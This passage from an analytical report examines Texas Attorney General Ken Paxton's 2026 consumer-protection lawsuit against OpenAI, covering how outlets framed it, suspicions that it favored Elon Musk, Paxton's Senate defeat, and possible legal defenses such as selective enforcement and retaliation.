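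The Texas Tribune had connected Paxton's lawsuits with his campaign before it knew of Musk's money. In May, it described the Discord suit as part of a flurry of suits ahead of the runoff and gave the runoff's date. In October, Klibanoff again wrote of a "flurry" and noted that Paxton was running for the Senate. She did not say in either version of the article that the election was eleven days away, so her readers had more reason to think about Musk than about the timing.

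Neither version quotes anyone accusing Paxton of helping Musk, or includes comments from Musk, Talarico or watchdog groups. Klibanoff mentions requesting comment only from OpenAI. She suggested a possible favor by putting accurate facts next to each other. That was fair, since readers needed to know about the money, but it is not evidence of what Paxton was thinking.

### The Washington Examiner

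The Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet, covered the suit on October 24 in Hallas's *Paxton sues OpenAI as Senate campaign nears end* (2026). The article ran under a longer headline, "Paxton sues OpenAI over 'litany of harms' as campaign races to win over voters."

Most readers would probably conclude from "as" that Paxton sued at least partly to win votes, because editors rarely put an unrelated fact in a headline. The word literally means only that he sued during the campaign. "Races" also makes the campaign sound hurried, which fits a close contest in its last days.

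The Examiner wrote that Paxton "sought to blame OpenAI for how people use the platform" to collect information on subjects such as suicide and mass shootings. This wording is close to a defense OpenAI might use, because it places responsibility on users. It also understates the case, since Texas alleges that ChatGPT itself encouraged self-harm and that OpenAI misled the public about the danger.

The summary therefore casts doubt on the suit's merits, but the strength of the case doesn't show whether Paxton filed it to win votes.

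The Examiner had covered Florida's suit more favorably. Its June headline was "Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices that endanger people," which presents the allegations almost as established. Its coverage that day began with Uthmeier's claim that OpenAI had knowingly put profits over safety. Florida sued five months before the November election, which explains why the June coverage lacked a campaign angle. The timing doesn't readily explain the different attitude toward OpenAI's responsibility, which may be due to different writers or editors.

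The Examiner did not mention Musk in its October headline or summary, and instead cited Paxton's need for votes in the headline. It had connected the two men in 2024, when its headline on Paxton's investigation of the advertising federation noted that Musk had sued the same group.

### Law360, Fox and WBAP

Law360, a news service for lawyers, kept to the legal claims. The summary of *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports the state's claims that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children. *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* (2026) had taken the same approach in June. Law360's subscribers mostly want to know who sued whom and under which law, so the lack of political coverage doesn't show that its editors thought Paxton had no political motive.

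Fox 7 in Austin and Fox 4 in Dallas both published Kite's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* (2026) on Monday, October 26. According to the summary, Paxton accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety marketing and of failing to protect young users. The Tribune had published its story about Musk three days earlier, but neither Musk nor the election appears in the headline or summary.

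WBAP is a talk radio station that airs the conservative hosts Mark Levin and Dan Bongino. The full headline of its *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026) added that Paxton was seeking a ChatGPT ban for "Texas Kids." The summary lists the penalty of $10,000 per violation and "independent safety reviews," a phrase that leaves out the evaluator's power to block new models.

If Paxton wanted publicity, WBAP's headline was the best he got from these outlets. It combined his name, a serious danger to children and a simple remedy, and its audience probably included many Republican voters.

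The table compares the outlets' headlines and summaries, which many people see without opening the article.

| Outlet | Main emphasis | Senate race mentioned | Musk mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Tribune, first version (Klibanoff) | Musk's rivalry with Altman and support for Paxton | Yes | Yes |
| Washington Examiner (Hallas) | The end of the campaign, and blame for users' conduct | Yes | No |
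| WBAP | Suicide claims, a ban for minors and penalties | No | No |
| Fox 7 and Fox 4 (Kite) | Deceptive marketing and harm to minors | No | No |
| Law360 | Harmful advice and addiction among children | No | No |

Smalley, reporting for a national audience, also noted that the Senate race was close. Someone who saw only the Fox, WBAP or Law360 headline could easily have missed that Paxton was a candidate.

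### Open accusations of a favor

Dingo Daily, a small, strongly partisan website, was much more direct than the Tribune. Its October 30 article *Elon Musk Gave $158 Million to Elect Ken Paxton* (Clementine, 2026) said that Paxton "keeps investigating Musk's enemies."

Clementine cited the magazine WIRED. Its sources said that starting in about 2021, lawyers in the attorney general's office were increasingly told whom and what to investigate by the state's executive branch, including Paxton and Governor Abbott.

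The sources' account is still weak evidence about Musk. An attorney general runs the office and may properly tell its lawyers what to investigate. Instructions from Abbott would be more surprising, because Texans elect the two officials separately. Clementine mentioned the account in the same sentence as Musk's decision to move Tesla's headquarters to Austin in 2021, but did not show that Musk had anything to do with the instructions. The instructions also began about five years before Musk's large gifts to help elect Paxton.

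WIRED also reported on a dispute over 1,400 pages of correspondence between Musk and Governor Abbott, whose office had called the messages too "intimate and embarrassing" to release. In late October a judge ordered Abbott to give them to Gina Hinojosa, a state representative and his Democratic opponent. Abbott appealed, and a court scheduled a hearing for November 2, the day before the election. The dispute did not cover any messages between Musk and Paxton, which would be much better evidence of a favor than the order of events.

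Suspicion that Paxton wanted to please Musk also predated the Senate race. In June 2022, Paxton announced an investigation into whether Twitter had misrepresented how many of its accounts were automated. Musk had agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion and was trying to escape or renegotiate the deal over the same issue. The newsletter Popular Information called the investigation "a transparent effort to curry favor with Elon Musk."

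In that episode, as in the OpenAI suit, Paxton used consumer protection powers against a company that Musk was fighting. But it happened four years before Musk's big gifts, so it could not have been repayment. Paxton may have hoped for Musk's future support, or simply shared his hostility to Twitter.

### What OpenAI, Musk and the candidates said

In the parts of its press release that Klibanoff quoted, Paxton's office did not explain why it sued in October or why it chose OpenAI over other chatbot makers.

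OpenAI had not answered the Tribune when the newspaper published the first version of its article. In the later version, a spokesperson said the company had worked with experts to reduce risks and build more safeguards. The spokesperson added that OpenAI would work with Texas and other states on policies for the entire AI industry, "not just one company."

OpenAI's answer may have been routine, since technology companies often ask for rules that also bind their competitors. It was also the closest OpenAI came to complaining about unequal treatment, because rules for the whole industry would cover Grok too. But Florida and eight other states had also sued OpenAI by then, so the company had reason to feel singled out even without Musk.

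The statement did not mention Musk, though OpenAI had often attacked him in public. In 2025, Musk sued over the use of ChatGPT in Apple devices, and OpenAI accused him of "waging a campaign of lawfare," or using lawsuits as a weapon, according to *Musk takes US OpenAI feud deep into Texas* (Wilts and Swift, 2025). In April 2026, OpenAI asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to consider investigating "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk and his associates, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI Wants California, Delaware to Probe Musk's 'Anti-Competitive Behavior'*.

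OpenAI was therefore probably being careful in October. It may have had no evidence that Musk was involved. It may also have wanted to avoid accusing an official who might soon be a senator and with whom it might have to negotiate a settlement. OpenAI had also asked two attorneys general to look into Musk, so it could not easily object if he had asked a third to look into OpenAI.

Musk was openly campaigning for Paxton around the time of the suit. Clementine reported that in the week before October 30, Musk wrote on X that "the fate of Texas and America is at stake" and told people to vote for Paxton that day. The post was not about OpenAI.

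Paxton had just sued OpenAI, the main rival of his largest backer, Elon Musk, which gave Talarico an obvious reason to criticize him. But criticizing the suit could have made Talarico look like he was defending OpenAI while campaigning against technology money. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he and Hinojosa had held events accusing their Republican rivals of taking donations connected to data centers and supporting the industry's expansion.

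### Rural anger at data centers

In *Data center backlash cracks rural Texas Republican wall*, published in the Tribune at 5 a.m. on October 23, Klibanoff and Mahajan (2026) reported that some rural Republicans were turning against their party over data centers, power lines and other large developments. Klibanoff's story on the suit followed almost ten hours later and did not mention data centers.

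They interviewed voters including Joie Miller, a 31-year-old lifelong Republican from rural Grimes County. Musk was building Terafab, an AI chip factory, a little over a mile from her in-laws' property. He projected it would be 50 times larger than the Pentagon. Trucks passed day and night, and large pieces of ash fell on the land. Miller blamed the party that had run Texas her whole life and planned to vote Democratic for the first time.

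Rural voters make up less than a fifth of the Texas electorate, but they usually support Republicans so heavily that they offset Democratic gains in cities and suburbs. When Democrat Beto O'Rourke nearly beat Senator Ted Cruz in 2018, Cruz won 75% of the rural vote. The Tribune calculated that O'Rourke would have needed to shift the rural margin by 15 points to win.

Talarico had 42% support in rural Texas in a late September 2026 Fox News poll, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Fed up with data centers and Big Tech* (2026), a reprint of the Tribune story. The rural part of a statewide poll is a small sample, so the figure may be too high. But Talarico and Hinojosa were both polling above 30% in rural Texas, where no Democrat running statewide had won a quarter of the vote since the Obama years.

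Paxton therefore had a good reason to look tough on technology companies in October, whatever Musk wanted. He filed the suit the same day the Tribune article appeared, so the article can't have prompted it, but the anger had been building for months. In August, strategists and pollsters from both parties told the Inquirer that voters connected data centers with higher electricity prices, water use, threats to farmland and a general fear of AI and large technology companies. Suing OpenAI could appeal to voters with that fear.

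The lawsuit would do nothing about noise, electricity bills or farmland. Suing Musk's competitor also wouldn't solve the problem of the factory that had turned Miller against the Republicans, because Musk was the one building it. Still, OpenAI was a convenient target because Paxton could oppose a large AI company without criticizing his biggest backer or the Texas Republicans who had welcomed data centers.

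### Ordinary enforcement

The coverage suggests three explanations for the suit, and more than one could be true. Law360 and the Fox stations presented it as ordinary enforcement. That is the whole explanation only if Paxton's office believed OpenAI had broken Texas law and would have sued at about the same time without an election or a donor to consider.

Paxton's record supports the first premise. After the runoff, he said he had sued large companies to protect children, and The Texas Tribune (2026) commented that "the stump speech has merit." Legal experts told the Tribune that he was among the most active attorneys general in suing technology companies, which the Tribune attributed to strong state laws and a sympathetic federal appeals court. Crowell & Moring described his cases as part of a nationwide trend in which federal regulators and private plaintiffs were also suing technology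 companies, often to force changes to their products.

By then, a coalition of state attorneys general was also investigating OpenAI. The company said on June 12 that it was cooperating with the coalition, which had asked for information on many subjects, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). If Texas belonged to the coalition, Paxton's office may have spent months preparing, which would make the October date look less suspicious.

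The best objection is that Texas did not treat Grok the same way. An office simply enforcing the law against dangerous chatbots should have had some interest in Grok too, and Paxton had not publicly explained the difference.

### Campaign publicity

The Examiner's headline suggested that Paxton sued to attract voters. That would mean he or his staff expected the suit to be popular and chose its date, or perhaps its boldest demands, with the election in mind. This could be true even if the case is strong and Musk had nothing to do with it.

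Journalists had been linking Paxton's suits to his Senate campaign for months. In March, Bloomberg Government credited his office's publicity with helping him lead the better-funded Cornyn in the polls. In June, the Tribune called his legal actions "a useful campaign tool." The subheading of Route Fifty's reprint *Big Tech finds a foe in Texas’ robust consumer protection laws* (2026) made a stronger claim, that he was "banking on" his technology lawsuits to win the seat.

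Paxton needed free publicity much less in October than in the primary, which is the main difficulty with this explanation. By then Texas PAC was advertising heavily for him, and Texans were already voting when he sued. A few days of news about OpenAI could add little to that advertising. But the race was close, the lawsuit cost his campaign nothing, and news coverage may have persuaded some people who ignored political ads.

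### A favor to Musk

The Tribune implied that Paxton might be helping his largest backer, and Clementine accused his office of doing so more generally. This explanation requires only that Paxton believed the suit would please or help Musk and that this belief changed what he did. Musk need not have asked for anything. If Paxton would have filed the same suit on the same day anyway, Musk's gain was a side effect.

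That Musk and Paxton struck a bargain is a stronger accusation and needs more evidence. The evidence would have to show that Musk gave money, or promised more, on the understanding that Paxton would act against OpenAI. The Tribune reported no such understanding, and Clementine's evidence about instructions to the office's lawyers doesn't establish one.

Musk's donations, his feud with Altman and Paxton's inaction on Grok make it plausible that Paxton sued as a favor to Musk. The strongest objection is that Florida and other states with no comparable reason to favor Musk had brought similar cases. That objection only partly answers the suspicion that Paxton chose the date, or added the ban on minors and the outside evaluator, partly to please Musk.

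## Paxton's defeat and the lawsuit after the election

Paxton lost the Senate election on November 3, 2026, by 12 percentage points. The suit against OpenAI continues without him because the plaintiff is the State of Texas. In January 2027, control of the case passes to Nathan Johnson, a Democrat who said during the campaign that Paxton left Musk's companies alone.

### The result

Talarico won with 5,447,080 votes (55.1%) to Paxton's 4,250,704 (43.0%). The margin of almost 1.2 million votes was much wider than the summer polls had suggested. Texas had last elected a Democrat to the Senate in 1988 (Cobler, 2026, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*).

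Every other Republican running statewide also lost, including the governor and lieutenant governor (Klibanoff and Mahajan, 2026, *Democrats seize power in Texas, ending decades of GOP dominance*). Such a broad defeat suggests that many voters were rejecting the whole party. But Paxton did worse than Mayes Middleton, the Republican candidate for attorney general, who lost to Johnson by 6.5 points and received about 253,000 more votes than Paxton.

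Middleton's campaign also had much less money in the fall. He spent close to $20 million of his own on the primary and runoff but cut back for the general election, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *In Major Upset, Nathan Johnson Takes Texas Attorney General’s Office for Democrats* (2026). He promised to run the office much as Paxton had, but without the scandals. Paxton's reputation may therefore explain part of the gap, though Talarico was also a better-funded opponent than Johnson.

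Musk's $168 million didn't make Paxton a stronger candidate than other Republicans, though Paxton might have lost by more without it. After the election, commentators mocked Musk for how little his money had achieved, and Musk said he felt foolish.

In a Texas Tribune interview reprinted by The Gilmer Mirror as *Attorney General-elect Nathan Johnson says he’ll scrutinize Paxton’s tenure* (2026), Johnson called the election a "massive, massive electoral rejection" of how Trump's administration was being run. Anger at Trump could explain why Republicans lost so many other races, but it explains less well why Paxton did worse than Middleton, who had tied himself closely to the president.

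The vote count can't show how much the OpenAI suit affected the race. Many Texans had already voted when Paxton filed it, and eleven days of news about a chatbot could hardly have changed a 12-point race. If he sued to win votes, the plan failed, but his loss is little evidence of whether that was his motive.

### What Johnson might do with the suit

Johnson, a state senator from Dallas and a corporate litigator, will be the first Democrat to serve as attorney general in almost 30 years. Under state law, most regular terms start on January 1, though the swearing-in may come some days later.

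On August 21, 2026, Johnson told Axios that Paxton had pursued many large technology companies but "leaves alone anyone affiliated with Elon Musk." He promised not to exempt his own "political friends and allies." Axios' *Texas AG candidate unveils "AI audit" plan* (2026) says Paxton's office did not respond. Johnson was campaigning against Paxton's record, so he had a reason to make the accusation. But he made it before the public knew that Musk was spending anything on Paxton's race and two months before Texas sued OpenAI, so he was objecting to Paxton's earlier conduct.

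Johnson complained that Paxton enforced the law selectively, which is a reason to investigate Musk's companies rather than to stop suing their competitors. He also wanted stricter rules for AI. He planned an "AI audit" of the state's consumer protection, competition and employment laws, and would give the Legislature a list of recommended changes within his first 30 days in office. He told Axios that statutes that seemed adequate three years earlier "might as well have been 3,000 years ago."

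He has since named consumer protection and antitrust enforcement among his most urgent priorities. Asch (2026) reported in *Texas’ new attorney general wants to focus on consumer protection* that he wanted to rebuild the office. A case accusing a technology company of deceiving children and their parents fits those priorities.

Johnson intends to review all of Paxton's lawsuits (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026, *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office*). He could keep the suit against OpenAI, narrow its demands, settle it or end it. University of Houston political scientist Brandon Rottinghaus said that an attorney general has "enormous discretion" over which cases to pursue or abandon (Rahman, 2026, *How Texas is already breaking from Ken Paxton's conservative agenda*).

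The state could easily end the lawsuit. A plaintiff in a Texas court can drop its claims by filing a notice called a nonsuit at almost any point before it has finished presenting its evidence, and the judge has little power to refuse. The state can usually sue again later unless it gives up that right.

Paxton's office used this procedure repeatedly after the election. On November 20 it filed nonsuits in two cases against out-of-state providers accused of mailing abortion pills into Texas (Henderson, 2026, *Paxton Drops Abortion Pill Lawsuits After Senate Loss*). By December 1 it had dropped almost two dozen suits. Among them, the Gilmer Mirror names cases against the Council on American-Islamic Relations, the Latino voting rights group Jolt and Annunciation House, a Catholic nonprofit that helps migrants. These differ greatly from a consumer protection suit against a large company, but the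 list is incomplete, and Paxton still had several weeks to drop the OpenAI case himself if he chose.

Johnson said Paxton's office was dropping the cases "so that I don't drop them," and that it would have kept them if they had merit. By that reasoning, keeping the OpenAI suit would suggest that Paxton's lawyers thought it had merit, but only weakly, because they had less reason to expect Johnson to drop a consumer protection case.

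If Johnson continues the suit, he must also decide whether to keep Ashley Keller and Tony Buzbee, the private lawyers Paxton used. He could replace them without dropping the state's claims. Paxton has defended hiring private lawyers by saying his office lacks the resources to fight large technology companies. The Texas Tribune's *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton is handing more of his office’s work* (2025) examined the practice and quoted a statement that the law exempts the office from some of the usual steps for soliciting bids. Paul Nolette, a political scientist at Marquette University, told the Tribune he would like to know why the work was "not going on the open market."

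The change of attorney general also makes the suit less useful to Musk, because Johnson has no evident reason to protect xAI. If Johnson continued the case against OpenAI and opened one over Grok, Texas would be acting against xAI as well as its competitor.

### The case since October

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no news reports of an answer from OpenAI, an attempt to move the case to federal court, a hearing or settlement talks. Coverage of the case itself seems to have stopped after October 26. Some of these may still have happened, because reporters often ignore routine court filings.

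OpenAI's deadline to respond to the lawsuit has probably passed. Under Texas court rules, a defendant's answer is due on the first Monday more than 20 days after it receives the lawsuit, so the earliest deadline was November 16. The deadline would be later if Texas was slow to deliver the lawsuit or agreed to an extension.

OpenAI's first response matters more than usual. The rules generally require a defendant to object to the court's jurisdiction before anything else, and to the choice of county no later than its answer, or lose those objections. If the judge rejected the jurisdiction objection, OpenAI could appeal immediately, which might delay a trial for many months.

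OpenAI would have difficulty moving the case to federal court. Companies often move cases there when a plaintiff from another state sues them, but a state does not count as a citizen of any state for this purpose. Texas also based its claims on its own laws, and a federal defense does not normally allow a defendant to move a case to federal court. OpenAI could still argue in state court that Section 230 or the First Amendment protects it.

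No outlet appears to have reported that the judge granted the temporary injunction Texas wanted against OpenAI. In May, by contrast, Texas obtained an emergency order against Discord on the day it sued. The judge in the OpenAI case may have had doubts, or Texas may not have pressed for a quick hearing.

### When motive matters in court

Liability under the DTPA depends only on whether a company deceived people, so OpenAI can't defeat the suit merely by proving that Paxton wanted votes or to please Musk. Attorneys general are elected, and many sue over popular causes. Dismissing every suit with a political benefit would protect unpopular companies that had broken the law.

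The Constitution makes some motives unlawful, however, and one defense is selective enforcement. In *State v. Malone Service Co.* (1992), a civil case against a waste disposal company, the Texas Supreme Court said a defendant must show that the state singled it out while leaving alone others in a similar position who had done the same thing. The defendant must also show that the state discriminated on purpose and for a forbidden reason, such as race, religion or a wish to stop people from exercising their constitutional rights.

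Grok, the obvious comparison, only partly meets the first requirement. Texas could reply that the main complaint about Grok was sexual images, while the main complaint about ChatGPT was encouragement of self-harm and violence. It could add that it accuses OpenAI of specific false statements. Paxton had also sued at least one other chatbot company, Character.AI, according to Axios. The second requirement is harder to meet, because sparing a donor's company, though unfair, is not discrimination by race or religion and does not by itself show that Texas wanted to stop OpenAI from exercising a right.

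OpenAI could try a broader version of the argument. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the US Supreme Court allowed an equal protection claim by one person whom the government treated differently for no rational reason. But Texas would need only a plausible reason for starting with OpenAI, and the deaths described in its petition are one.

Retaliation is a separate defense that depends on what OpenAI said. The company would have to meet the same test that Media Matters met in its case against Paxton. OpenAI had publicly criticized Musk and asked two other attorneys general to consider investigating him, and the Constitution protects both activities. OpenAI would still have to connect them to Paxton's decision, and there is no public evidence that he cared about either.

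Even with such evidence, Texas could win by proving that it would have sued anyway. The Supreme Court established that defense in *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), a case about a teacher who lost his job partly because he had called a radio station. Florida's complaint and the eight suits filed on October 14 would support this defense because they show that attorneys general with other interests had decided to sue. They would do less to explain why Texas asked for a ban on minors and an outside evaluator.

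OpenAI could bring a retaliation claim in federal court and ask the judge to stop the Texas suit. Federal judges usually refuse to interfere with a state's enforcement case already under way, but they make an exception if the state brought it in bad faith. ActBlue's success against Paxton in June shows such an order is possible. It would be harder to get once Johnson took over, because OpenAI would have to explain why a Democrat who criticized Paxton's treatment of Musk was continuing a suit meant to help Musk.

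Motive could still affect the case in smaller ways. A judge has more freedom in deciding what an injunction should require than in deciding whether OpenAI deceived anyone, so evidence that someone added the evaluator to slow down a competitor might persuade the judge to order a milder one. It would also embarrass the state in settlement talks.

The best chance of finding it may be outside the lawsuit. If OpenAI demanded the office's messages about Musk, the state would probably say that many were privileged or irrelevant. Johnson will control those records from January. He told the Tribune that part of his job was to look at how the office had been run and "shine some light on some things, if it's there," but he would not say whether Paxton or his deputies would face scrutiny.

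### Bribery and campaign ethics

Bribery is a much more serious accusation than favoritism, and nobody has produced evidence of it here. It requires that someone give or promise a benefit in return for an official act. Filing a lawsuit is an official act, but it would be difficult to prove that Paxton filed this one in return for Musk's money.

The legal standard for proving corruption is especially high for political contributions, because donors normally support candidates whose decisions they expect to like. In *McCormick v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court held that an official who takes a campaign contribution commits extortion under federal law only if he explicitly promises to do, or not to do, something official in return. Texas's bribery statute goes further by requiring direct evidence of an express agreement, so prosecutors can't ask a jury to infer one from the dates and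 amounts of contributions. This rule may not cover money spent on a federal race, since Texas campaign finance law mostly doesn't apply to federal candidates.

A donation to a super PAC can be part of a bribe. In 2015, federal prosecutors charged Senator Robert Menendez of New Jersey with helping a friend, the eye doctor Salomon Melgen, in return for gifts that included $600,000 for a super PAC supporting Democratic Senate candidates. The jury could not agree on a verdict. In January 2018, the judge acquitted both men on the charges about political contributions because prosecutors had not shown an explicit exchange, even though they had evidence of favors and gifts over several years. The public record on Musk and Paxton contains large gifts and a later lawsuit, but no promise or request connecting them.

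An official can violate ethics rules on campaigning even if there is no donor or exchange. Section 556.004 of the Texas Government Code forbids a state officer to use official authority to affect the result of an election. Texas criminal law also punishes officials who misuse state property or employees to obtain a benefit. The clearest violation would be an employee doing campaign work on state time.

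It is harder to show that a lawsuit broke these rules, because suing companies is part of the attorney general's job. An investigator would need something like an email showing that Paxton's staff picked the filing date to help his campaign, and even then Paxton could argue that he also had a proper reason to sue. His unrequested reversal of Cornyn's old legal opinions looks easier to challenge under them. Any penalty would fall on Paxton personally, and Texas could continue its case against OpenAI.
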